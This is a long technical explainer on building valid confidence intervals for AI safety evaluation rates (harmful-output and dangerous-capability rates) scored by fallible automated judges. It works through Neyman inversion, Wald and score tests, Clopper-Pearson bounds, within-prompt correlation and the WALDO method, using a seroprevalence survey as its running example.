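# Confidence intervals for AI safety evaluation rates scored by an automated judge: Neyman inversion, Wald-type tests and conditional coverage

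## Harm rates, automated judges and what a confidence interval promises

Many safety tests of large language models produce a percentage, such as the share of a model's answers that are harmful or the share of dangerous tasks that it completes. The percentage comes from a finite sample of answers, so a second run of the same test would give a slightly different one. A confidence interval is a range, computed from the sample, that expresses this uncertainty. A 95% interval should contain the true percentage in 95% of repetitions. The statistics are old and fairly well understood when a person judges every answer correctly. Often, though, another model judges the answers, and it makes mistakes. An interval that ignores those mistakes can miss the true percentage far more than 5% of the time.

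### What laboratories measure

A harmful-output rate is the share of a model's answers, on some set of requests, that help with something harmful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports the complement, a "harmless response rate". Anthropic sent the model requests that were harmful or clearly broke its usage policy, across 16 policy areas and seven languages, and counted the responses that did not facilitate the harm. The rate was 94.67% (± 0.73%) through the programming interface and 99.53% (± 0.08%) with the standing instructions that Anthropic adds on its consumer site, so the harmful-output rates were 5.33% and 0.47%.

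Software can do this kind of grading. OpenAI's *evaluations hub* describes an "autograder" that scores answers on the company's tests for disallowed content, and one of its two main checks is whether the answer is free of unsafe output. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a Claude model that grades answers for political even-handedness. The US government's AI Safety Institute has also used automated grading, and its safeguards evaluation (US AISI, 2024) has appendices on how it developed its LLM judge and on the prompt for its automated grader.

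A dangerous-capability rate is the share of tasks a model completes. ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), has 869 challenges. In each one, the model gets a known software vulnerability and must produce a working attack. It succeeds only if it retrieves a secret string from the target machine and an agent-based judge then confirms that the attack used the intended vulnerability and no shortcut. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

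Both companies have found fault with automated grading. On another hacking benchmark, SEC-bench Pro, OpenAI concluded that the public grader could not accurately trace a crash to its root cause, and it added a second agent to audit the attempts. Anthropic tested whether the model could design DNA fragments that get past the screening at gene synthesis companies. The model met all five criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens. Anthropic put little weight on differences in the scores because the automatic scoring may reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that would not yield a functional virus. A judge can make only these two kinds of error, and each needs a separate error rate.

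### The flagged rate and its bias

An answer is positive when it is harmful or completes the dangerous task. The true rate, θ, is the probability that an answer drawn from the evaluation's distribution is positive by the reference standard, which is usually a careful human label. θ therefore depends on both the distribution and the standard. OpenAI built its main safety benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. For those benchmarks, θ is a rate for hard cases, and a confidence interval for it does not describe ordinary use. Anthropic deliberately graded its harmful-request test conservatively, and flagged many answers that actively discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. Whether those flags are errors depends on what the reference standard counts as harm.

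The judge is the trained model or classifier that labels each answer as harmful or not. Its sensitivity, s, is the probability that it flags a harmful answer. Its false positive rate, f, is the probability that it flags a harmless one. Medical statisticians usually report the specificity, 1 − f, instead. The difference s − f is Youden's index, J, which measures the judge's quality. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags carry no information. Evaluators estimate s and f from a calibration set of answers that both humans and the judge have labelled. The test set contains answers from the model under evaluation, most or all of which only the judge has labelled.

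The probability that the judge flags a test answer, p, follows from two lines of bookkeeping. Harmful answers make up a fraction θ of the distribution, and the judge flags a fraction s of them. Harmless answers make up the remaining 1 − θ, and the judge flags a fraction f of those. So

p = sθ + f(1 − θ) = f + Jθ.

The flagged rate rises linearly with slope J, from f at θ = 0 to s at θ = 1. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derive the same equation for language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They also give the extreme case of a judge that puts the same label on every answer. Its J is 0, so the flagged rate would be the same for a harmless model and a harmful one.

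Most published scores are raw flagged rates, that is, estimates of p. The gap between p and the true rate is

p − θ = f(1 − θ) − (1 − s)θ.

False alarms raise the raw rate and missed harms lower it, and the two effects cancel only at θ = f / (f + 1 − s). The raw rate overstates harm below that point and understates it above. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, and they find that raw accuracy is too high whenever true accuracy is under 75%. They treat "correct" as the positive label. If "incorrect" is the positive label instead, as harm is here, the same judge has s = 0.7 and f = 0.1, and it overstates the rate of incorrect answers whenever the true rate is below 25%.

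Safety evaluations of well-behaved models fall at the low end of this line, where f accounts for most of the measured rate. A grader with a false positive rate of 0.5% would produce about the 0.47% harmful-output rate above even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Anthropic's grader may well be much better than that, but if the ± 0.08% reflects only the sampling of prompts, it doesn't account for grader error. Lee and colleagues point out that existing methods for computing error bars on benchmark scores assume that the judge's labels are correct.

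### A running example

Suppose a judge flags 50 of 3,300 test answers. On the calibration set, it flags 2 of the 401 answers that humans labelled harmless and 103 of the 122 they labelled harmful.

| Sample | Answers | Flags | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, true labels unknown | 3,300 | 50 | p ≈ 1.52% |
| Calibration set, harmless | 401 | 2 | f ≈ 0.50% |
| Calibration set, harmful | 122 | 103 | s ≈ 84.4% |

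These counts come from an antibody survey of Santa Clara County, California, in April 2020, not from an AI laboratory. *Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence* (DiCiccio, Romano and colleagues, 2021) uses them to compare interval methods. The 3,300 were participants whose blood researchers tested for coronavirus antibodies, the 401 were blood samples from before the epidemic, and the 122 were samples from confirmed patients. The statistical problem is the same when answers replace people, harm replaces past infection and the judge replaces the antibody test: there are three independent samples, each with its own unknown probability of a positive. The survey team estimated that the county had more than fifty times as many infections as the official count, and their confidence intervals drew enough criticism that they issued a revision within weeks. In it they also disclosed that the figure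 of 103 was too high by two. DiCiccio and colleagues keep the original count, and so does this example.

The judge flagged 50 of 3,300 answers, a raw rate of 1.5%, but some of those flags may be false alarms. It also flagged two of 401 harmless answers, which gives an estimated false positive rate f of 0.5%. If nearly all 3,300 answers are harmless, that rate would produce about 16 false alarms, a third of the 50 flags. The true f could be higher, because two flags are too few to estimate it precisely. With a false positive rate of 1.5%, false alarms alone could account for all 50 flags, and a judge with that rate would still flag two or fewer of 401 harmless answers about 6% of the time.

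The calibration set provides information about θ only through s and f. Harmful answers make up 23% of it (122 of 523) only because someone chose to collect that many, so this share does not estimate θ.

If the estimates of s and f were exactly right, the judge's J would be 0.84 and the flagged rate would relate to the true rate like this:

| True rate θ | Flagged rate p | Share of flags that are false alarms |
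|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.58% | 86% |
| 1% | 1.34% | 37% |
| 3.1% | 3.1% | 16% |
| 10% | 8.9% | 5% |

When the true rate is one in a thousand, the raw rate is nearly six times the true rate. False positives and misses cancel at a true rate of about 3.1%, and above that the misses outnumber the false positives, so the raw rate is too low.

Collecting more test answers makes the ordinary interval less likely to contain the true rate. The ordinary 95% interval around the raw rate runs from about 1.1% to 1.9%. Suppose the true rate is 1% and the evaluators collect a hundred times as many test answers. The raw rate settles near p, about 1.34%, and the interval shrinks to about ± 0.04 percentage points, so it almost never contains 1%. Wald-type intervals can correct for this bias if they use estimates of s and f and account for the uncertainty in those estimates.

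Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable. If the judge has the same s and f on both models, f cancels out and the raw gap equals J times the true gap. When J is positive, the ranking is preserved and the gap looks a little smaller than it is. However, judges can err differently on different models, so the condition may not hold.

### Coverage at every true rate, and coverage on average

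Coverage is the probability, over repetitions of the data collection, that the interval contains the true rate θ. In the running example, one repetition means drawing all three samples again, with sizes 3,300, 401 and 122, and computing a new interval from the new counts. The true rate is fixed, so only the endpoints change between repetitions. A computed interval either contains θ or does not, so the "95%" describes the procedure that generated it.

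Rerunning an evaluation thousands of times is impractical, but a computer can simulate the repetitions. DiCiccio and colleagues fix the three probabilities at chosen values, generate many sets of counts, build an interval from each set, and record how often the true value falls inside, below or above the interval. The advertised 95% is the nominal level, and the share of simulated intervals that contain the true value estimates the actual coverage at those values. The two kinds of miss are worth separating because an interval that lies wholly below the true rate makes a model look safer than it is, and a procedure can reach 95% coverage overall while nearly all its misses are of this kind.

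The simulation's result can depend on the parameter values it starts from, so a promise of 95% coverage is ambiguous. The strict reading, and the usual one for a confidence interval, is conditional coverage, which means that the procedure covers the true rate θ at least 95% of the time for every fixed value of θ. The parameters s and f are also unknown. Statisticians call them nuisance parameters because they affect the data but are not the target of the estimate. Conditional coverage must therefore hold at every combination of θ, s and f.

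The weaker reading is marginal coverage, which is coverage averaged over a distribution of true rates. For example, if nine in ten evaluations have true rates above 1% and the rest measure rarer harms, a procedure that covers the true rate 98.9% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second has 95% marginal coverage. Someone who works only on rare, severe harms would still get intervals that miss the true rate two times in five. A procedure can even have 95% marginal coverage without using any data. If 95% of models have true rates under 10%, always reporting "0 to 10%" is enough, although that interval never covers the true rate of a model whose rate is 20%.

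### Credible intervals and conformal intervals

Two other kinds of interval turn up in this area with "95%" attached, and neither makes the strict promise.

A Bayesian credible interval starts from a prior, a probability distribution over θ, s and f that represents what the analyst believed before seeing the data. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the counts, and a 95% credible interval contains 95% of the resulting probability for θ. Readers can then say what most of them want to say, "given these data, there is a 95% chance that the true rate is in this interval", but that statement depends on the prior. If the true values are drawn from that prior, the intervals contain the true rate 95% of the time on average over the draws, which is marginal coverage. At a fixed true rate, coverage can be above or below 95%.

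The prior matters more when there is less data, and there is little data on false positives. The observed false positive rate is 2 in 401, or 0.50%. A flat prior, which treats every value of f as equally likely beforehand, raises the expected value to 3 in 403, or 0.74%, before the test set is taken into account. The expected number of false alarms among the 3,300 answers then rises from about 16 to about 25, which is half of all the flags. Another analyst might use evidence from similar judges and get a different estimate. The Bayesian approach is reasonable, and Gelman and Carpenter used it in a 2020 analysis of the same antibody survey, which DiCiccio and colleagues regard as complementary to their own.

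Conformal prediction instead gives an interval for the score of one answer. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judges that rate texts on a scale such as 1 to 5. The simplest version measures the gap between the predicted and human ratings for each text in a calibration set, then finds a margin that about 95% of the gaps stay within. The interval for a new text is its predicted rating plus or minus that margin. With n calibration texts and a nominal level of 1 − α, the chance that the interval contains the human rating lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). This guarantee holds whatever the shape of the data, as long as the calibration texts and the new text are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order.

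Such an interval can be wide, because it has to allow for the judge's error on a single text. Sheng and colleagues tested nine methods for constructing these intervals. When GPT-4o mini judged the coherence of summaries, one method's intervals covered 93% of the human ratings and averaged 2.87 points wide on a five-point scale. Judging more summaries would not narrow them, although an interval for a rate does narrow as the test set grows.

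Coverage of individual answers also doesn't tell us the overall rate. If 1% of answers are harmful, a procedure that always predicts "harmless" is right about 99% of them. It meets a 95% coverage target but gives no information about θ. The running example would also violate the exchangeability condition, because 23% of its calibration answers are harmful by design and the share among its test answers must be far lower. An interval for the true rate can still be valid despite that mismatch, provided that s and f are the same in both sets.

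## The Neyman construction and the Wald statistic for a single rate

Suppose for now that the judge never makes a mistake. Then s = 1 and f = 0, the flagged rate equals the true rate θ, and evaluators don't need a calibration set. All that remains is a count: X of the n test answers are harmful. If the answers are independent, X has a binomial distribution,

P(X = x) = [n! / (x! (n − x)!)] θˣ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˣ,

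and in particular the chance of seeing no harmful answers at all is (1 − θ)ⁿ. This is about as simple as estimation gets, and the most common interval for it still fails badly when harm is rare.

### Building an interval out of tests

The modern theory of confidence intervals comes from the statistician Jerzy Neyman. Neyman (1937), in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*, looked for two functions of the data, a lower and an upper limit, that would enclose the unknown parameter with a probability fixed in advance. He required conditional coverage, at every value of every unknown parameter. (Neyman wrote α for the confidence level, such as 0.95. Most later authors use α for the error rate, 0.05, and so does the notation here.)

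Neyman's solution builds the interval from hypothesis tests, one for each candidate rate θ0 between 0 and 1. If the true rate were θ0 = 1%, for example, 300 answers would contain three harmful ones on average, and the binomial formula gives the probability of every possible count. The next step is to choose a set of counts whose total probability under θ0 is at least 95%, which Neyman called the region of acceptance, A(θ0). The test rejects θ0 when the observed count falls outside A(θ0). It therefore rejects a true θ0 at most 5% of the time, which makes it a test of level α = 0.05.

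The steps so far do not use the observed data. In the last step, called inversion, the evaluator takes the observed count x and keeps each θ0 whose region contains it. These values form the confidence set C(x).

There are many ways to choose the regions. One is to cut off at most 2.5% of the probability in each tail, which for 300 answers gives regions like these:

| Candidate rate θ0 | Counts accepted | Probability of those counts under θ0 |
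|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 to 2 | 99.6% |
| 0.5% | 0 to 4 | 98.2% |
| 1% | 0 to 7 | 98.9% |
| 2% | 2 to 11 | 96.5% |

Each row of the table is a test of one rate, and the confidence set for a count contains the rates whose acceptance regions include that count. A count of 0 lies in the first three regions but not the fourth, so its set includes 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% but not 2%. The set for a count of 5 includes 1% and 2% but not the two smaller rates.

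The proof that coverage holds takes two lines. By the definition of C, the set C(X) contains the true rate θ exactly when X falls in A(θ). Therefore

P_θ(θ ∈ C(X)) = P_θ(X ∈ A(θ)) ≥ 1 − α,

where the subscript means that θ is the true rate. The argument needs no large samples, no prior and no normal curve. It also uses only one of the tests, the test of the value that happens to be true. The others could be badly made and coverage at θ would survive. But nobody knows which value is true, so every test has to have level α.

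Neyman suggested an experiment that readers could run themselves. In each of 400 estimation problems, two random numbers come from a range starting at zero, and the task is to estimate the top of the range. The true top is 1 for 155 of the problems, 2 for 37, 10 for 8, 20 for 10 and 30 for the remaining 190. Intervals with a nominal level of 75% should contain the true value in about 75% of the problems, and Neyman wrote that a figure outside 69% to 81% would be extremely surprising. He added that readers could change the mixture of true values as they liked. If the intervals had only marginal coverage, the result would depend on the mixture.

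Coverage doesn't guarantee that the set is an interval, so Neyman added conditions that do. Every possible sample must fall in at least one acceptance region, or some data would produce an empty set. If a sample falls in the regions for two values of θ, it must also fall in the regions for all the values between them, or the set would have a hole. Neyman's first design for the two-number problem had 75% acceptance regions but failed the first condition, because some pairs of numbers fell in none of them.

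He also showed that an apparently good choice of regions can fail when there are nuisance parameters, because the probability of a region may depend on those parameters. Inverting tests when s and f are unknown therefore takes further work.

### The Wald and score statistics

A test statistic gives a systematic way to choose the regions. It measures how badly each count disagrees with θ0, and the region consists of the counts for which the disagreement stays below a critical value. Write θ̂ = x/n for the observed rate. The Wald statistic, named after Abraham Wald, is the squared distance between the estimate and the candidate, divided by the estimated variance of the estimate:

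W(θ0) = (θ̂ − θ0)² / [θ̂(1 − θ̂)/n].

In large samples θ̂ is approximately normal. If θ0 is true, W then approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 3.84 (the square of 1.96) 5% of the time. Keeping every θ0 with W(θ0) ≤ 3.84 gives the familiar interval

θ̂ ± 1.96 √[θ̂(1 − θ̂)/n].

This is the Wald interval, the standard error bar for AI evaluations with right-or-wrong scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), an Anthropic paper that brought survey statistics to language-model testing, recommends it for independent questions.

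The score statistic differs in one place. It takes the variance at the hypothesised value:

(θ̂ − θ0)² / [θ0(1 − θ0)/n].

This is arguably more natural, because a test of θ0 assumes that θ0 is true, which makes the variance known. With the same cutoff of 3.84, it gives a quadratic equation in θ0 whose solutions are the ends of the Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927.

The choice of variance matters at low rates. Suppose 3 of 300 answers are harmful, so that θ̂ is 1%, and consider a candidate rate of 2.5%. The Wald statistic is 6.8, well above the cutoff, while the score statistic is 2.8, below it. A true rate of 2.5% would produce three or fewer harmful answers 5.7% of the time, so a test that allows 2.5% in each tail should not reject it. The score test therefore gives the better answer. The Wald test rejects because a low count lowers both the estimate and its estimated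 variance.

### No harmful answers in 300

When the count is zero, the estimate θ̂ and its estimated variance are both 0, so the Wald interval runs from 0 to 0. Taken literally, this would mean that 300 harmless answers prove the model never gives a harmful one. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the interval also shrinks to a single point on small benchmarks when a model gets every question right or every question wrong.

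Suppose the true rate is 0.1%. Then 300 answers contain no harmful ones with probability 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%, and the Wald interval is the single point 0, which misses the true rate. Coverage is therefore at most 26%, not the nominal 95%, and all of these misses make the model look safer than it is. This sample size is realistic, since StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, has 313 harmful requests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model with a true rate of 0.1% would give no harmful answers on it 73.1% of the time. Bringing that probability below 5% would take about 3,000 independent prompts.

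Neyman's construction works with any statistic, provided that the critical value is right at each θ0. We can therefore keep the Wald statistic W, even though its denominator can be zero, and replace the cutoff. The cutoff of 3.84 comes from a normal approximation, which is poor for rare events. For each θ0, the new cutoff is the smallest value that W exceeds at most 5% of the time under the binomial distribution.

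For any θ0 above zero, a count of 0 makes W infinite. If θ0 is 0.1%, this happens 74% of the time, so no finite cutoff can hold the rejection rate to 5%. The critical value has to be infinite, and a count of 0 doesn't exceed it. The same is true for every θ0 at which zero harmful answers have a probability above 5%. The boundary is where (1 − θ0)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives

θ0 = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%.

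Above this rate the critical value is finite and the test rejects. At θ0 = 0 the only possible count is 0, so the test accepts that rate. The confidence set is therefore 0 to 0.99%, with guaranteed coverage. The same statistic gave the interval of zero width, so the undercoverage came from the cutoff.

That lesson has a limit, because the statistic still determines which values the set contains. The Wald statistic ranks a count of zero as the strongest possible evidence against every positive rate. For rates below 0.99%, that one outcome uses up the whole error allowance, so the critical value is infinite and the repaired test never rejects, however many harmful answers turn up. If 30 of the 300 answers were harmful, the set would include rates around 10%, exclude 2%, but include 0.5%, which is the kind of hole that Neyman's conditions rule out.

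For a single binomial rate, a computer can find exact critical values in moments. For harder problems, where the statistic's distribution has no formula, Masserano, Dorigo and colleagues (2023, *Simulator-Based Inference with WALDO*) learn the critical values from simulated data.

### The Clopper-Pearson limit

The standard exact interval for a binomial rate is older than these repairs. Clopper and Pearson published it in 1934, and it uses the equal-tailed regions in the table above. The upper limit is the rate at which a count as low as the one observed has probability α/2, and the lower limit is the rate at which a count as high has probability α/2. With no harmful answers the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is

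1 − (α/2)^(1/n) = 1 − 0.025^(1/300) = 1.22%.

| Method | 95% set after 0 harmful answers in 300 |
|---|---|
| Wald statistic, cutoff 3.84 | 0 to 0 |
| Wald statistic, exact cutoff at each θ0 | 0 to 0.99% |
| Clopper-Pearson, two-sided | 0 to 1.22% |
| Score statistic, cutoff 3.84 (Wilson) | 0 to 1.26% |

The two exact limits differ because half of the 5% in the Clopper-Pearson interval is for surprisingly high counts. An evaluator who wants only an upper bound can put the whole 5% in the lower tail and report 0.99%. This bound is close to 3/n, which medical statisticians call the rule of three. Kaur gives an upper bound of 0.57% for no harmful answers in 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark.

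However, the evaluator has to choose between the one-sided bound and the two-sided interval before seeing the count. Suppose someone reports the two-sided interval unless the count is zero, in which case they report the one-sided bound. At a true rate of 1%, zero harmful answers occur 4.9% of the time, and the reported upper bound of 0.99% is then just below the true rate. Counts of 8 or more occur another 1.1% of the time, and the two-sided interval is then entirely above the true rate. The combined procedure therefore misses the true rate about 6% of the time, although each method is valid when used alone.

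Safety researchers have started to use the exact interval. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply it to the probability that a model answers one fixed prompt harmfully. In their example, they vary the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's wording is. They found no harmful answers at 0.7, so the lower limit was zero, and four at 1.0. They object that the lower limit is uninformative for rare harms, and they search for harmful answers directly and add up their probabilities. Their guarantee takes the labels as given, so if the judge is a fallible classifier, it holds only for the flagged rate.

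### Why exact intervals cover too often

At a true rate of 1%, the equal-tailed region for 300 answers runs from 0 to 7 and has 98.9% probability. Dropping the count of 7 leaves 96.7%, while dropping 0 instead leaves 93.9%, which is below the required 95%. Because counts are whole numbers, no choice of counts gives exactly 95% at every θ0, so a region that guarantees at least 95% must exceed it at some rates. Neyman's original condition asked for equality, which continuous measurements allow. For counts, only a procedure that adds artificial randomization can achieve it.

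The rounding is largest at the low rates typical of safety evaluations. For every true rate below 1.22%, a count of zero has a probability above 2.5%, so the equal-tailed test cannot reject for a low count and half of its error allowance goes unused. Clopper-Pearson coverage is therefore at least 97.5% throughout this range. Any interval that misses the true rate lies above it, making the model look more dangerous than it is.

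Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" unless the user insists that coverage never falls below the nominal level. For samples of 40 or fewer, they prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with the Jeffreys prior. For larger samples, they prefer a simple adjustment that adds about two successes and two failures to the data before applying the Wald formula. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for language-model evaluations.

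Those recommendations suit ordinary benchmarks better than rare harms. The Wilson interval is approximate, and Brown and colleagues show that its coverage dips when the true rate is close to zero. In large samples, coverage falls to about 84% near a true rate of 0.18/n, which is about 0.06% for 300 answers. This happens because a single harmful answer produces an interval whose lower end is just above the true rate. For a claim that a severe harm is very rare, the extra width of the Clopper-Pearson interval seems acceptable.

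### How badly the Wald interval covers

The Wald interval has problems beyond the zero count. Brown and colleagues calculated its coverage directly for many rates and sample sizes, and found that the coverage varies erratically. It doesn't improve steadily as the sample grows, and it can be poor even for rates near 50%.

| True rate | Sample size | Actual coverage of the 95% Wald interval |
|---|---|---|
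| 50% | 17 | 95.1% |
| 50% | 40 | 91.9% |
| 20% | 30 | 94.6% |
| 20% | 98 | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 591 | 94.5% |
| 0.5% | 592 | 79.2% |
| 0.5% | 953 | 94.8% |
| 0.5% | 954 | 85.2% |

Coverage drops between n = 591 and n = 592 because the Wald interval for exactly one harmful answer stops reaching 0.5%. The upper end of that interval is about 2.96/n, which is slightly above 0.5% at n = 591 and slightly below it at n = 592. From then on, the interval misses when the count is 1 as well as when it is 0. A count of 1 has a probability of about 15%, so adding one prompt can lower coverage by about 15 percentage points. The drop at n = 954 happens when the interval for two harmful answers also stops reaching 0.5%.

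For any fixed sample size, the Wald interval's coverage tends to zero as the true rate does. Textbooks try to avoid this problem with rules such as "use the interval only if nθ and n(1 − θ) are at least 5". Brown and colleagues show that this rule doesn't work, because even in the limit of large samples, the minimum coverage under it is no higher than 87.5%. Requiring 10 instead of 5 raises that limit only to 92.6%. An evaluator also can't check the rule without knowing θ. Substituting θ̂ doesn't help, because coverage is defined over all possible samples, including those that fail the check.

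Simulations that average over true rates can hide most of the Wald interval's undercoverage at low rates. Bowyer and colleagues drew rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and found that nominal 95% Wald intervals covered the true rate 92.5% of the time at a sample size of 100. This is marginal coverage, and only one draw in a hundred has a true rate under 1%. At a fixed rate of 0.5%, 100 answers contain no harmful ones 61% of the time. The Wald interval is then the single point 0, which excludes the true rate, so coverage is at most 39%.

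### Power and the size of the set

An interval from 0 to 100% has perfect coverage, so coverage can't be the only aim. Neyman used his two-number problem to compare two valid systems of 75% intervals, one based on the sum of the numbers and the other on the larger number. When both numbers were 1, the first system gave an interval from 1.33 to 4 and the second gave one from 1 to 2. Both systems have the same coverage, but the second always gives an interval at least a quarter shorter.

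What makes one set smaller than another is the power of the tests behind it, meaning the probability that a test rejects a value that is in fact false. J. K. Ghosh and John Pratt independently published the exact relation in 1961. If θ is the true rate, then

E_θ[length of C(X)] = ∫ P_θ(θ0 ∈ C(X)) dθ0,

where the integral runs over all candidate values. (Whether it includes θ itself makes no difference, because a single point has no length.) The proof writes the length of the set as the integral of an indicator that equals 1 when θ0 is in the set and 0 otherwise. Taking the expectation inside the integral turns the indicator into a probability.

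A confidence set formed by inverting a test contains θ0 exactly when the test of θ0 fails to reject. The probability inside the integral is therefore one minus the power of that test when the true value is θ. So the expected length of the interval is the integral, over all false values θ0, of the probability of failing to reject θ0.

The identity is easy to check for a model that never gives harmful answers, because the count is always 0. The Clopper-Pearson tests have no power against rates up to 1.22% and always reject higher rates, so the integral is 1.22 percentage points, which is the length of the interval. The Wald test with exact cutoffs gives a shorter interval in this case, 0.99 points long. But it has no power against positive rates up to 0.99%, whatever the true rate is. If the true rate were 10%, those rates would still add 0.99 points to the expected length, while the Clopper-Pearson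 tests would reject nearly all of them. The choice between the two depends on which true rates the evaluator thinks likely. A wrong guess makes the interval wider on average but doesn't compromise its coverage.

The identity also holds for invalid tests, so a short interval is not necessarily a good one. Brown and colleagues compared four intervals for samples of 25 and found that the Wald interval had the shortest expected length when the true rate was below 13.3%. The interval is short partly because the Wald test rejects true values along with false ones.

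No choice of statistic can add information to the sample. Kaur compares true rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a reduction of the kind that safety reports announce. A result of no harmful answers in 520 is 0.77 times as probable under the higher rate as under the lower. Because this result would occur more than half the time under either rate, any valid 95% confidence set must contain both rates when it occurs.

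### Repeated answers to the same prompt

The binomial formula assumes that the answers are independent. Evaluators often sample several answers to each prompt, and a prompt that produces one harmful answer is likely to produce more. A thousand answers may then contain much less information than one answer to each of a thousand prompts.

Let ρ be the correlation between the labels of two answers to the same prompt. It equals the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts. If ρ is 0, the prompt makes no difference, and if ρ is 1, each prompt produces either harmful answers every time or none. With k prompts and m answers to each, every answer contributes its own variance plus its covariance with the m − 1 other answers to its prompt, so the observed rate has variance

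θ(1 − θ)/(km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) takes from Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. For 100 prompts with 10 answers each and ρ = 0.5, it is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 1,000 answers are then equivalent to 1,000/5.5, or about 182, independent ones, and a correct interval is about 2.3 times as wide as the naive one. Sampling more answers per prompt hardly helps, because as m grows the effective number of answers approaches k/ρ, which here is 200.

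Correlations of this size occur in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models mention individuals by name, found a within-prompt correlation of 0.258. With 20 answers per prompt, the design effect was 5.90, so 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones. Repeated verdicts from a judge can be even more redundant. On one benchmark in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

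Prompts can also be related, as when benchmark designers write many from one template or translate one question into several languages. Miller compared naive standard errors with clustered ones, which add the products of the deviations within each group of related questions. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and 1.88 times the naive one on a mathematics test in several languages. When a single question is answered repeatedly, Miller advises averaging the scores for that question before computing the standard error across questions.

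These corrections adjust only the variance, which is not enough when the count is zero. If all 1,000 answers are harmless, the clustered standard error is zero because every deviation from the mean is zero. ρ can't be estimated either, because the answers don't vary within or between prompts. The naive Clopper-Pearson interval for 0 in 1,000 has an upper limit of 0.37%. Replacing 1,000 with 182 in the formula raises the limit to 2.0%, but Kaur warns against this because the interval is defined for a whole number of independent trials, while the design effect describes only a variance. Kaur recommends modelling the dependence, for instance with a beta-binomial distribution, in which each prompt has its own harm rate drawn from a beta distribution.

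With ρ = 0.5, the beta-binomial upper limit for 100 prompts with 10 harmless answers each is about 1.3%. The shortcut was too pessimistic in this case, but ignoring the clustering is worse. At a true rate of 0.4%, all 1,000 answers would be harmless only 1.8% of the time if they were independent, but 31% of the time under the beta-binomial model. Each time this happens, the naive interval misses the true rate. An evaluator can't estimate ρ from a run without harmful answers, so ρ has to come from earlier runs or a cautious assumption.

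Whether repeated answers are independent depends on the rate being estimated. Nazeri and colleagues sample one prompt many times. The draws are independent for estimating that prompt's harm rate, so the ordinary binomial interval is correct. Independence becomes a problem when the target is a rate over a distribution of prompts. Kaur describes a published case where the two kinds of rate are hard to separate. The model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The exact 95% interval for that share of prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful, so readers can't calculate the harm rate for individual responses, which are what users receive.

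## WALDO: valid intervals from a trained predictor's estimates

The distribution of a count of harmful answers has a formula, but the data in many scientific problems don't have one. For example, particle physicists want to estimate the energy of a muon (a heavier relative of the electron) from the traces it leaves in a detector. Nobody can write down the probability of each possible trace, but a simulator can generate realistic traces for any chosen energy. Physicists can train a neural network to predict energy from these simulated traces, then apply it to real muons.

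Masserano and colleagues developed WALDO to turn such predictions into intervals with conditional coverage. It keeps Neyman's inversion and the form of the Wald statistic, and learns the rest from simulations.

### The pull of the training set

Let D be the whole observed dataset. A predictor that minimises squared error learns something close to the conditional mean, m(D), which is the average value of θ among training examples with data like D. That average depends on how common each value of θ was in training, so the training distribution acts as a prior, even if no one intended it as one.

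Suppose a perfect judge labels 300 answers from each of many simulated models, and the models' true harm rates follow a beta(1, 99) distribution, which has a mean of 1%. For a model with x harmful answers, the predictor returns the conditional mean of the true rate, (x + 1)/400. If the true rate is 5%, x averages 15 and the prediction averages 4%. If the true rate is 0.1%, the prediction averages 0.33%, more than three times too high. Despite these biases, no other rule has a smaller average squared error on models from this distribution. The predictor minimises that error by shifting each model's estimate towards the 1% mean.

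Masserano and colleagues call this prediction bias, and the obvious interval around a prediction has the same bias. The conditional variance v(D) measures the spread of θ among training examples that look like D. If the conditional distribution is roughly normal, the prediction interval m(D) ± 1.96 √v(D) contains θ about 95% of the time, but only on average over the training distribution, which is marginal coverage.

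Some researchers train a network to output a full posterior distribution instead of one number. The posterior depends on the training distribution in the same way, and the network only approximates it. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) argues that such approximations should ideally come with a guarantee that their regions are not too small. Carzon, Masserano and colleagues show in *Trustworthy scientific inference for inverse problems with generative models* (2025) that even the exact posterior would give only marginal coverage.

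### The statistic and its three simulated samples

For a single parameter, the WALDO statistic is

τ(D; θ0) = (m(D) − θ0)² / v(D).

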